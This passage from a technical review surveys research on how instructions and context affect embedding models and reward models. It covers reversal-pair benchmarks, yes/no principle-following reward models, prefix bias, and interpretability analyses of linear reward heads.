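Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, ran the irrelevant-text control with linear classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared plain text with text accompanied by either a task prompt (five for each of four tasks) or one of five strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" Relevance had no consistent effect. On toxicity and film reviews, prompts tended to help BERT, even when they were random, and every prompt made GPT-2 worse. On those two tasks, relevant prompts clearly beat random ones only for BERT, and that advantage disappeared on news topics.

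They also tested a constant shift directly, by computing one vector for the prompt and averaging it with each text's vector. The classifier's score stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 whichever prompt they used, as the theory predicts.

These results are a warning about untrained backbones, but all three models date from 2018 or 2019 and none had learned to follow instructions. The main experiments also averaged over tokens instead of using the last one. Poulis and colleagues found that a correctness question did matter in newer models.

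Even current embedding models can score well with irrelevant instructions. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tried about 50 instructions on eight such models, including requests for unrelated tasks and a line of random keystrokes. On one task, finding the answers to science questions, relevant instructions scored higher as a group for seven of the eight models. But if there were n relevant instructions, they filled only 14% to 57% of the top n places. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models, the random keystrokes were among the best instructions. In seven models, instructions tended to score higher the less they moved the question's embedding, so good instructions may have scored well partly because they did little harm.

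Even among relevant instructions, wording affects embedding models' scores. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six models with about 40 suitable instructions for each of 11 datasets. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 2% to 6% of the mean, but for the BGE models it reached 30% to 45% on some tasks. Trying a few wordings could raise a score by up to ten percentage points. Any of the six models could rank first if it was given its best instructions and the others their worst. The robustness to instruction changes that Su and colleagues reported for INSTRUCTOR evidently does not hold for instruction-conditioned embeddings in general.

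Three of the 11 datasets are classification tasks, which the benchmark scores by training a logistic regression on the embeddings (*MMTEB*, 2025). On two of the three, the BGE models' published scores fell near the bottom of the range for other reasonable wordings of the instruction. A learned linear head can therefore also be sensitive to wording. A comparison between one evaluation instruction and none, such as a single-instruction version of Xue's experiment, could come out several points higher or lower if the instruction were worded differently.

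### When the instruction asks for an answer and the model finds the question

Suppose a user searches for "What is the capital of Australia?" with an instruction to retrieve the answer, and the collection also contains "Which city is Australia's capital?" That question is closer in meaning to the query than the answer is, but it doesn't answer the query. Standard benchmarks rarely include such paraphrases, so Myntti and colleagues added one for every query. In question answering, this reduced how often Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first from 72% to 1%. Adding unrelated questions instead reduced it only to 69%. With the paraphrases added, the right passage was still among the top five 78% of the time, usually behind the reworded question.

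This is the same model that followed the instruction well on IntentEmotion. The difference may be due to which texts receive the instruction. IntentEmotion gives it to every text, while a search system gives it only to the query, so the instruction has to move the query away from other questions and towards answers. Adding a constant vector c to the query could do this, because it changes the similarity between query q and document d from q·d to q·d + c·d, which could raise every answer above every question. In a reward model, both responses receive the instruction, so the same shift would cancel when their scores are compared. Success at retrieval would therefore be weak evidence about a reward head, and this model failed at retrieval even though a constant shift could have been enough.

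Myntti and colleagues traced the failure to training, which normally includes no examples that penalise the model for retrieving a paraphrase of the query. They fine-tuned the model on two instructions, one asking for the answer and one asking for similar text, so that the same paraphrase was wrong under the first and right under the second. Accuracy with paraphrases present rose from 1% to 47%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on the same data, but without paraphrases as wrong answers, brought no such improvement.

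Models may also use an instruction mainly for its keywords. Luo and Chatziafratis cite this as a finding of FollowIR, a benchmark that tests whether search models follow detailed instructions. An instruction to ignore length could then make length more prominent, because the model might react to the word "length".

### Aspects that similarity misses and a linear classifier finds

Luo and Chatziafratis also developed a method that shows more directly what an instruction changes. They give an instruction-tuned language model a text followed by a question and record how much the model attends to each word just before it answers. They then use these attention weights in a separate embedding model that never receives the question. Because the question comes after the text, it affects the embedding only by changing which of the text's tokens the language model attends to.

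With word weights from Qwen3-1.7B, five embedding models that had scored 100 on IntentEmotion scored between 125 and 158. On the news articles, V-measure rose by 9 to 13 points. Shuffling the weights among the words, or taking them from another text, kept at most about a third of the gain, so it mattered which words got more weight. The question had almost no effect on attention in the first half of the language model and a growing effect after that. The effect was much smaller at every depth in base models, which had no instruction tuning.

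Luo and Chatziafratis compared clustering with linear probes on the same embeddings. The probes predicted an article's country from the original embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy. The new weights changed this accuracy by less than a point but raised the V-measure for country by 15 to 27 points. The original embeddings therefore already contained the country information, in a form that a trained linear classifier could use but a similarity measure could not.

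The results were different when the task was to identify the type of one marked name in a single sentence, often among several other names. The new weights raised the probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points. The original embedding had mixed the marked name with the rest of the sentence, and the new weights made its type easier to identify by concentrating on the name.

In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made embeddings reflect the requested aspect of a text without changing the embedding model or its input. They had GPT-4o-mini sort about 3,000 texts into categories that suited the instruction, then trained a linear map to bring embeddings from the same category together. With BGE embeddings, this raised V-measure on the news articles from 55.9 to 75.6, compared with 72.7 for InBedder. The IntentEmotion score rose from 43 to 97.

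A scalar head could adjust its weights to produce the same rankings without the map. In these experiments, a linear readout of generic embeddings could do much of what an instruction is meant to do, given enough labels.

### What carries over to a reward head

The large gains in similarity tests probably overstate how much an evaluation instruction helps a reward model. An aspect of the text has to be prominent to affect cosine similarity, while a scalar head can learn to read a faint one from enough comparisons. The results for news articles therefore support the explanation that the instruction produced Xue's gains by reducing the number of labels the head needs, and they give little reason to expect the gains to last as data grow. The results for marked names give more reason to expect a lasting gain, at least where quality depends on a small part of the text, such as one false sentence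 in a long response.

The choice of backbone should also matter. Yamada and Zhang tested how well embeddings matched human ratings of how similar two texts are in a stated respect, such as the animals they describe. The correlation was 0.37 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and 0.22 for the base version. With 70 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.11, so size did not make up for the missing instruction tuning. But the base models in the table gained as much as the tuned ones from naming the product category, so they respond to some requests. A study of evaluation instructions should report whether it started from a base or instruction-tuned checkpoint, and ideally test both.

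Embedding models trained to follow instructions are weaker evidence here, because their training can reward them for treating the same text differently under different instructions. Myntti and colleagues' fine-tuning worked because the right answer depended on the instruction. Reward models that learn to follow a stated criterion also get this training signal, but PIRA does not. Any change in what PIRA's head reads would therefore have to come mostly from how the pretrained backbone already responds to a request for evaluation.

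## Changing the instruction given to a trained reward model

Embedding models follow an instruction most reliably when their training makes the right answer depend on it. Researchers can test whether this is also true of reward models by changing only the wording of a trained model's input. The weights stay fixed, so any change in ranking must come from the representations, as the representation claim requires.

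Average accuracy can stay the same even when a new instruction changes many rankings, as long as about as many become wrong as become right. The best tests therefore use pairs of responses whose correct order is known to depend on the instruction.

### Pairs whose ranking should reverse

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), introduced a dataset of such pairs. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza business. Which is better depends on whether the criterion is nutritional facts or economic impact. A second version replaces each criterion with a scenario that only implies it, such as a pupil writing the essay for a nutrition class. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data. When the researchers judged 100 examples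 of each kind without seeing the labels, they agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

Because every pair comes with two contexts that call for opposite rankings, a reward model that ignores the context gets about half of the rankings right. Pitis and colleagues tested several scalar reward models trained on ordinary comparisons, and one that they fine-tuned on reversals. For Mistral RM, they put the criterion before the conversation, in a request to continue the conversation in whatever way would score highest under that criterion.

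The table also covers Multifaceted Bench and Preference Bench. The contexts in Multifaceted Bench come from system prompts, and its pairs are ambiguous without them. Preference Bench has a criterion for each pair, but one response is usually better regardless of the criterion. Each cell gives pairwise accuracy without the context, then with it.

| Reward model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Preference Bench |
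|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma RM (2B) | 51.1 / 76.1 | 51.1 / 65.5 | 50.8 / 59.7 | 85.2 / 86.1 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 / 86.7 | 51.0 / 74.9 | 51.6 / 67.9 | 89.4 / 91.5 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 / 87.6 | 52.3 / 77.3 | 50.2 / 65.5 | 88.8 / 91.0 |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1 / 98.5 | 51.1 / 96.2 | 51.7 / 78.7 | 91.3 / 91.9 |

A model that keeps the same ranking under both criteria is right only once, so it must reverse its ranking to be right both times. If the tested criteria are a fair sample of both sides, an accuracy of 86.7% means that Mistral RM reversed its ranking correctly in at least 73% of the pairs (2 × 0.867 − 1). For scenarios, the same calculation gives at least 50%. This is strong evidence for the representation claim, and the instruction was placed before the response. In the probing experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a correctness question in that position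 had little effect unless there was a cue to answer at the end.

Some of the success may come from matching words, since a criterion that mentions nutrition will share vocabulary with a response about nutrition. With the scenarios, which were written to avoid stating the criterion, accuracy fell by about ten points or more for all three models without special training.

The criterion was part of a request for a response, and ordinary preference data already train a reward model to favour the response that does what the user asked. The head could therefore be reading a single feature, how well the response fits the request, while the context determines what fits. That would be enough to support the representation claim but not the feature claim.

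### How much a stated criterion should help

Pitis and colleagues also derive a bound that helps explain the last column of the table. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two responses under the intended criterion c, and let Δ̂_c be a reward model's estimate of it. If nobody states the criterion and the model in effect assumes another one, ĉ, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

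The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct criterion. The second is the extra error from using the wrong one. Stating the criterion removes only the second term, which is large for the pineapple essays and small for pairs where almost any reasonable criterion favours the same response. On Preference Bench, stating the criterion added only one or two points.

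Evaluation instructions usually name general qualities, such as helpfulness. Pitis and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on two standard benchmarks, using one sentence for each category of data to describe the wanted response. Mistral RM improved from 89.1% to 90.5% on HHH and from 81.8% to 83.3% on RewardBench. HHH has only about 220 pairs, so the gain there is about three pairs. Some of the sentences also revealed a lot about which response was preferred. For example, the sentence for dangerous requests said that the response refuses. As with InternLM2's domain prompts, part of the gain could come from telling the model what kind of data it is scoring.

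### Asking for a bad answer

A reward model that fully followed its instructions could also prefer the worse response when asked. Pitis and colleagues tested this with a criterion in which they asked for examples of poor responses and told the model to rate them higher. They used 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. With no criterion, Mistral RM agreed with the voters 77.6% of the time. With this criterion, agreement fell only to 64.8%, whereas reversing every ranking would have lowered it to 22.4%. UltraRM's agreement fell from 77.1% to 71.9%.

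The request had more effect on Preference Bench, where agreement fell from 89.4% to 50.5% for Mistral RM and from 88.8% to 46.7% for UltraRM. Even there, neither model came close to a full reversal. The opposite-day instruction that Lampinen and colleagues tried also did not reverse the order by itself.

Another criterion asked for nonsense and random ratings. Mistral RM still agreed with the original labels 66.7% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 80.8% on Preference Bench. This test is harder to interpret because a scalar head cannot give random scores to a fixed input, and a model could reasonably prefer whichever response makes less sense. The request for bad answers has a clearly correct ranking, so it is better evidence that these models often ignore their context.

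This case probably differs from the pineapple essays because both of those essays are good, so a criterion only has to favor one over the other. A request for bad answers has to overcome all of the reward models' training, in which the better response in every comparison was supposed to get the higher score.

### A score from "Yes" and "No"

Some developers have built reward models specifically to follow written criteria. An early example is SALMON (2023), which introduced "instructable reward models". Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that SALMON's developers released a chatbot trained with the method but not the reward model or its training data. They also did not systematically study how well the reward model adapted to new principles.

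Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained a reward model that needs no new scalar head. The input contains the conversation and the response, followed by a request to say whether the response satisfies a principle, such as "clarity of expression", with only "Yes" or "No". The reward is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

where u_Yes and u_No are the rows of the output layer for the two words. This is the readout of a generative judge, with "Yes" and "No" in place of the letters A and B, and the principle is part of a suffix.

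The training data came from people's written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses. A language model extracted principles from the feedback and noted whether the response met each one. For instance, a reviewer might praise code for following the user's requirements but complain that it lacks comments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 training examples, with 1,414 distinct principles.

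The loss applies to one response at a time, so shifting every reward by the same constant affects training, unlike in a Bradley–Terry model. About 65% of the labels before the consensus filter were "Yes", and the resulting bias towards "Yes" mostly shifts all rewards together.

To test whether the model follows principles, Wang, Zeng and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a principle and the other does not. The model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, chose correctly for 91.6% of them. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, without seeing any principle, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. A response that avoids errors, repetition or missing information is usually the better response overall, so a model can ignore the principle and still do well. The reversal pairs are a much harder test, because a model that ignores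 the context scores 50% on them.

### Less reliance on style

Some of the best evidence for the feature claim comes from testing the same models on a benchmark called RM-Bench. Its hard pairs combine a correct, concise response with an incorrect one that is detailed and well formatted. In easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in normal pairs the styles match. A head that relies on length and formatting should do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

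Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested four versions. The table shows accuracy.

| Training | Principle at test time | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | None | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 |
| Yes or no, one principle | Helpfulness | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 |
| Yes or no, many principles | Accuracy of information | 85.3 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Yes or no, many principles | Chosen for each category | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 |

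The model in the last row scores 16.3 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on hard pairs and 3.7 points lower on easy ones. A general improvement in accuracy would have raised both scores. One would expect this pattern from a model that relies less on style. The comparison between hard and easy pairs resembles the test with longer and shorter correct responses that would help to interpret Xue's results.

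However, the two models also differ in their labels, loss and readout. The version trained only on helpfulness shares the yes-or-no format and already has about half of the gain on hard pairs. The other half could come from training on many principles, which would support the feature claim, or from naming accuracy as the principle at test time, which would support only the representation claim. Giving the many-principle model "helpfulness" or an irrelevant principle would help separate these explanations, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues do not report such a test.

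Their results on another benchmark, JudgeBench, are a reason for caution about how much the principle's meaning affects the scores. For its reasoning problems, they used the principle "ethical compliance", and the model scored 74.5%, compared with 69.4% for "accuracy of information", which seems far more relevant. On knowledge questions, changing "accuracy" to "accuracy of information" lowered the score from 74.0% to 70.1%. These categories are small, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, if the scores depended mainly on the principle's meaning, "ethical compliance" should not have done better than "accuracy of information" on reasoning problems.

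### Writing out the judgement

RewardAnything also keeps the language model's output layer, but it writes its scores as text. Given a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, it writes its reasoning, then a score for each response and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using about 4,000 examples and 150 principles. They tested it on 50 other principles in the RABench benchmark. The benchmark's labels come from the consensus of four language models, and people checked them.

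RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of the pairs correctly. A version trained and tested without principles got 67.4%, and three ordinary scalar reward models got between 63.0% and 71.4%. The principle clearly helps, but a model that never sees one still does much better than chance. The responses came from ten language models that had all tried to follow the principle, and a stronger model will often have followed it better, whatever the principle was.

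Without its written reasoning, RewardAnything scored 73.9%, not far above the 71.3% that Qwen3-8B scored before training. The model normally reads this reasoning as input when it writes a score, and the reasoning can spell out how the principle applies to each response. A scalar head has no such intermediate text, so an evaluation instruction can affect its score only within a single pass through the backbone.

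The reasoning does not always give an advantage. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that RewardAnything scored 73.5% on PrincipleBench, below all the scalar models they tried. They also corrected its overall RM-Bench score from the reported 86.4% to 83.1%, because the original figure was averaged over examples, while the benchmark averages over domains. Their own single-token model scored 83.6%.

### Examples of a user's choices instead of a criterion

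A reward model can also learn about a user's preferences from the user's earlier choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put four previous comparisons before each response and labelled one response in each comparison "chosen" and the other "rejected". They trained reward models with a linear head on two small backbones, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their simplest dataset, UF-P-2, has two types of user, one who prefers the more helpful response and one who prefers the more honest response.

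They then swapped some of the labels and changed no other text. They kept only swaps after which every type of user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other target response. A model that used the labels correctly should therefore have changed its prediction each time. Only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed, on average over three datasets and both backbones.

The models did use the examples. On UF-P-2, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1% for Qwen and from 49.6% to 99.8% for Llama, but accuracy on new data was only 53.3% and 51.9%. The four comparisons came from a pool of 100, so almost every training input had its own combination. The models could apparently use the combination to recognise an input and recall its label, without working out what the user liked. Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the models relied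 on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

They also trained and tested Qwen with an instruction that explained the labels and asked the model to reward responses similar to the chosen ones. On UF-P-2, the share of predictions that changed rose slightly, from 6.8% to 9.0%, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On UF-P-4, which has four types of user, the share fell from 20.8% to 8.2% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Although this instruction was in the input throughout training, as an evaluation instruction would be, it did not make the model use the labels.

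The information was there to use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues developed another method, which writes each comparison into the weights of some of the backbone's MLP layers:

W_new = W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are internal activations at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, η sets the size of the change, and v is a learned projection of the head direction. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the sign of the update. In a single transformer block, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the effect on the score difference between two new responses. With this method, changing the labels changed 77.8% of predictions, and accuracy on UF-P-2 rose to about 75% for both backbones.

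All the updates use the same v, so together they make a rank-1 change to the weights. *Learning without training* showed that context in the input already acts on an MLP like a rank-1 change. So the examples in the input might have been able to produce an effect of this form, but ordinary training did not lead to it.

### The best thing and the worst thing

Changing the user's question is another way to see how much a reward model depends on its prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) to score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

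The scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in all ten models. For "worst", words with negative meanings tended to score higher than positive ones, so changing the instruction did affect the scores. With "best", the scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models, but with "worst", they distinguished more finely among negative words in only five.

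The ranking for "worst" was far from the reverse of the ranking for "best". Suppose a token scores s_b for "best" and s_w for "worst". The average, (s_b + s_w)/2, is the part of the score that both questions share, and half the difference, (s_b − s_w)/2, is the part that changes sign with the question. If the model had only reversed its scores, the average would be the same for every token. Instead, Christian and colleagues found many tokens with low scores for both questions and a few with high scores for both, such as "depends" and "impossible".

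The part of the score common to both questions can be reasonable, since a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either and "depends" is a cautious answer to both. But some of it seems to have little to do with quality. After controlling for sentiment, more frequent English words still scored higher in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best".

This experiment changed the task rather than the instruction for judging it, and the responses were single tokens. It shows that a trained head can score the same word very differently after a one-word change in the prompt. It also shows that part of the ranking can stay the same regardless of the prompt, which makes a large change in scores weaker evidence than a reversal.

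### The same text in front of both responses

Text in the input can also change rankings unintentionally. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether putting short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of responses affected the score. These statements do not ask for an evaluation, and they can differ between the two responses in a pair.

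The researchers' main example was a reward model trained from Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit. It took both responses as one input and gave a scalar score, and the researchers compared its scores for the two possible orders. When the responses were identical except that one began with "I am a woman.", the model preferred that one 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy was normally about 79%, but it fell by 18 points when the statement was put in front of only the worse response and rose by 9 points when it was put in front of only the better one.

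Putting the same statement in front of both responses changed accuracy by less than half a point for both statements about gender and all three about race. A text that greatly changes the score can therefore have almost no effect on average accuracy when both responses receive it, as we would expect if it shifted both scores by about the same amount. Kumar and colleagues report only averages, so some individual rankings may have changed in opposite directions.

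Both responses normally get the same evaluation instruction, so a large effect on their scores is weak evidence that the instruction changes their ranking.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Before training, the backbones differed in which statement they favoured. After training on advice from Reddit, all but the smallest models favoured statements by women over statements by men or no statement. Models trained on Anthropic's conversations, whose responses are written by chatbots, favoured having no statement. The effect of added text on a reward model therefore depends heavily on the comparisons it was trained on.

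### Training data that make the context matter

The fine-tuning experiments by Pitis and colleagues show this most directly. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral RM for one pass over about 34,000 comparisons. About 60% came from the reversal data, half with criteria and half with scenarios. For each reversal pair, they picked one of the two opposite contexts at random, so a model that used only the prompt and responses could predict the label no better than chance. The remaining comparisons were ordinary ones with a vague context, such as "Overall quality".

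The fine-tuned model did much better on new reversal pairs, and it also improved on data unlike its training set. None of the reversal data had asked for bad answers, but when the model was asked for them, its agreement with the original labels fell to 51.8% on Chatbot Arena and 29.3% on Preference Bench, compared with 64.8% and 50.5% for Mistral RM. Without any context, its accuracy on HHH and RewardBench stayed about the same or rose slightly.

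Comparing training sets helps isolate the cause. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral RM on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection, the training set for Preference Bench. Each comparison has a criterion, but the better response is usually clear without it. Neither training set in the table includes data from Multifaceted Bench or Chatbot Arena. For Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 inferred a criterion after seeing which response the voter preferred. This makes all the scores in that column too high, but they can still be compared with each other.

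| Fine-tuning data for Mistral RM | Multifaceted Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 85.9 |
| Criteria that seldom decide the ranking | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| Mostly contexts that decide the ranking | 78.7 | 90.9 |

The models learned to use the context in new situations when they could not predict the labels without it. Having a criterion in every training input was evidently not enough. The training sets also differ in topic and in how GPT-4 generated them, but the starting model and training settings were the same, so this is good evidence that the results differed because of whether the labels depended on the context.

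Such labels are not always enough either. On UF-P-2, the labels also depended on the context, since the model without examples did no better than chance even on its training data. Yet the models with examples memorised the training set and learned little that generalised. Yu and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning on RewardAnything's training data gave 62.3% accuracy, worse than the untrained backbone, while reinforcement learning on the same data gave 81.9%.

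The successes and failures differ partly in how directly the context states what to look for. Mistral RM was right most often with criteria, less often with scenarios, and least often, 70.7% of the time, with profiles that described a user's general tastes. In UF-P-2, the model has to work out the criterion from four comparisons before it can apply it.

Another experiment by Pitis and colleagues suggests that this step matters. They created five artificial users and had GPT-4 infer a profile of each from some of the user's choices, so the reward model only had to apply the profile. Without a profile, the fine-tuned Mistral model agreed with the users 52.8% of the time on average. This rose to 63.7% with a profile based on 2 choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the user's true profile. For one user, agreement rose from 31.3% without a profile to 81.5% with the true one, so most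 of the rankings must have changed.

Written summaries do not always help, however. In experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a method that summarised each user's choices reached about 51% to 52% on UF-P-2, no better than giving the model the choices themselves. The method learned its own way of summarising, and its backbones were at least seven times smaller than Mistral RM, which probably explains part of the gap. But a small backbone can learn to follow a stated criterion. After fine-tuning on the reversal data, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked 96.8% of new pairs correctly when given a criterion, ahead of the much larger UltraRM.

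The type of readout seems to matter less, since models with either type can respond to a criterion. The models that Pitis and colleagues tested use a scalar head and a prefix, while the yes-or-no model keeps the pretrained output layer and uses a suffix. No experiment here compares the two readouts with the same backbone and data, so there could still be a smaller difference between them.

Training can also teach a reward model to ignore added text. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison, put randomly chosen statements about gender or race in front of the responses, and left the labels unchanged. After the model was also trained on these copies, its accuracy depended much less on the statements, including some it had not seen in training. Accuracy on the original data hardly changed.

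PIRA's training may have a similar effect, since it varies the added text but not the label. One could test this directly by giving the reversal pairs to a trained PIRA model and to a reward model trained on plain input, then counting how often each model's ranking follows the criterion. If the plain-input model followed it more often, PIRA's training would have taught the head to rely on what its instructions have in common and ignore the specific request in each.

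## What inspection of reward heads has found

Changing the instruction shows whether a reward model's rankings change, but little about which features produce them. With a linear head, researchers can study those features more directly by inspecting the head direction w. Nadaf's software library *reward-lens* collects tools for doing so. Nadaf tried it on two reward models built on eight-billion-parameter Llama backbones.

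### How a score splits along the head direction

In each layer of the backbone, attention and the MLP each add a vector to a running total at the last token. The representation is the sum of these vectors, so the reward splits in the same way:

r = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Here e is the last token's initial vector, and aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add in layer l. A 32-layer model has 65 contributions. They add up exactly only if one applies the backbone's final rescaling to all of them with the same factor. Stopping the sum after layer l gives the score that the head would assign if the backbone ended there.

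One can also split the representation by meaning. Let v be a direction of length one for a concept such as confidence, usually the average difference between the representations of confident and unconfident text. The part of h along v contributes (w·v)(v·h) to the reward. A sparse autoencoder extends this to thousands of directions. It is a network that learns to approximate each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set:

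h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + c

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, dᵢ is its direction and c is a constant. Feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the reward.

### The depth at which preferences form

Nadaf studied two reward models using about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. One model, a version of Skywork-Reward, has an ordinary scalar head. The other, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. It has no single head direction, so the library uses the average of the 19 by default.

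For each pair, Nadaf recorded the depth at which the running score difference first reached half its final value. In Skywork-Reward, this happened 90% to 93% of the way through the backbone on average, depending on the kind of pair. In ArmoRM, the averages were between 64% and 78%, and individual pairs varied much more.

Skywork-Reward's head learned to read the last layer, but earlier layers could contain the same information along other directions. The late figure for this model therefore does not mean that the backbone computes the judgement only in its last few layers. Li and colleagues trained separate heads at different layers of their frozen models and found that the best layer was never the last. In a 36-layer model with eight billion parameters, it was 12 layers from the top. In a smaller model, moving the head down six layers raised accuracy by 5.8 points.

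Layer profiles may also be too similar across models to help compare heads. Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM have very different heads, but their profiles had correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 when tested on one representative pair of each of three kinds.

### Large contributions with small effects

In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs about helpfulness, safety or correctness. Nadaf used activation patching to test whether large contributors also have large effects. This method replaces a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in score.

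Contributions did not predict these effects. Across 64 components, the mean rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the effect was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf ran this causal test on only one pair per dimension, so each mean covers three pairs. The six individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. These results show that contributions can be misleading, but three pairs per model are too few to estimate how often.

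On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the model can make up for a missing component. That explanation fits the last MLP poorly, because only the final rescaling and the head come after it. Perhaps that MLP adds about the same amount to both responses' scores, so its contribution cancels in the ranking, as the bias does.

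The first MLP's effect is also hard to interpret. It is nearly five times the average score difference on helpfulness pairs, which was 6.4. The two responses contain different words, so patching an early layer replaces the vectors for one response's tokens with vectors for the other's, which may disrupt the model's processing in general.

### Concepts and sparse features

Nadaf also measured the cosine between the head direction and six concept directions. For Skywork-Reward, the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, far above the magnitude of about 0.016 that is typical for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. ArmoRM's cosines were all between −0.052 and 0.080, though for that model Nadaf compared each concept with an average of 19 directions.

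Nadaf also compared Skywork-Reward's scores for responses with more and less of properties similar to agreement, verbosity and confidence. The model penalised these properties, although the findings above suggest that it rewards them. The last column gives the effect in standard deviations, with negative values where the model penalised the property.

| Concept direction | Cosine with the head | Property in the responses | Effect on score |
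|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | Sycophancy | −5.82 (2 pairs) |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | Length | −1.13 (3 pairs) |
| Confidence | 0.261 | Confidence | −2.08 (2 pairs) |

With so few pairs, the effects are only a rough check. Even without them, the cosines look suspicious, because confidence and hedging are near opposites but both have positive cosines. The concept directions may all reflect some other property of the example texts.

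Nadaf added each concept direction to the model's activations as a causal test, and the score rose almost linearly. For all six concepts in Skywork-Reward, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. Adding a vector just before a linear head would produce this pattern by arithmetic alone, so the test adds little information beyond the cosines.

Nadaf's library can split a reward by sparse-autoencoder feature, but Nadaf has not yet run that analysis. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder into the reward model itself. They kept the first half of a Llama 3 backbone, attached an autoencoder they had trained on web text, and trained a linear head on its features. The version with the eight-billion-parameter backbone has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

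GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features based on texts that activated them. The head had positive weights on features for calculations and ethical considerations, and negative weights on those for offensive language and harmful advice. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weight on one safety feature, the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while other rewards hardly changed. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features seem to help.

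Some of these features exist before any reward training. *SparseRM* (2025) links four of the ten most prominent truthfulness features in Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned language model, to judging whether statements are correct. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety features in a trained reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data. An autoencoder could also help compare heads trained on two input formats, since it gives both a common list of features, but it would have to approximate both kinds of representation equally well.

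### Preferences that come from the backbone

If heads draw on pretrained features, the choice of backbone should affect what a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a follow-up to the "greatest thing" experiment, using ten open reward models and 54 prompts. It compared how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

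Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the probabilities the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before any instruction tuning or reward training.

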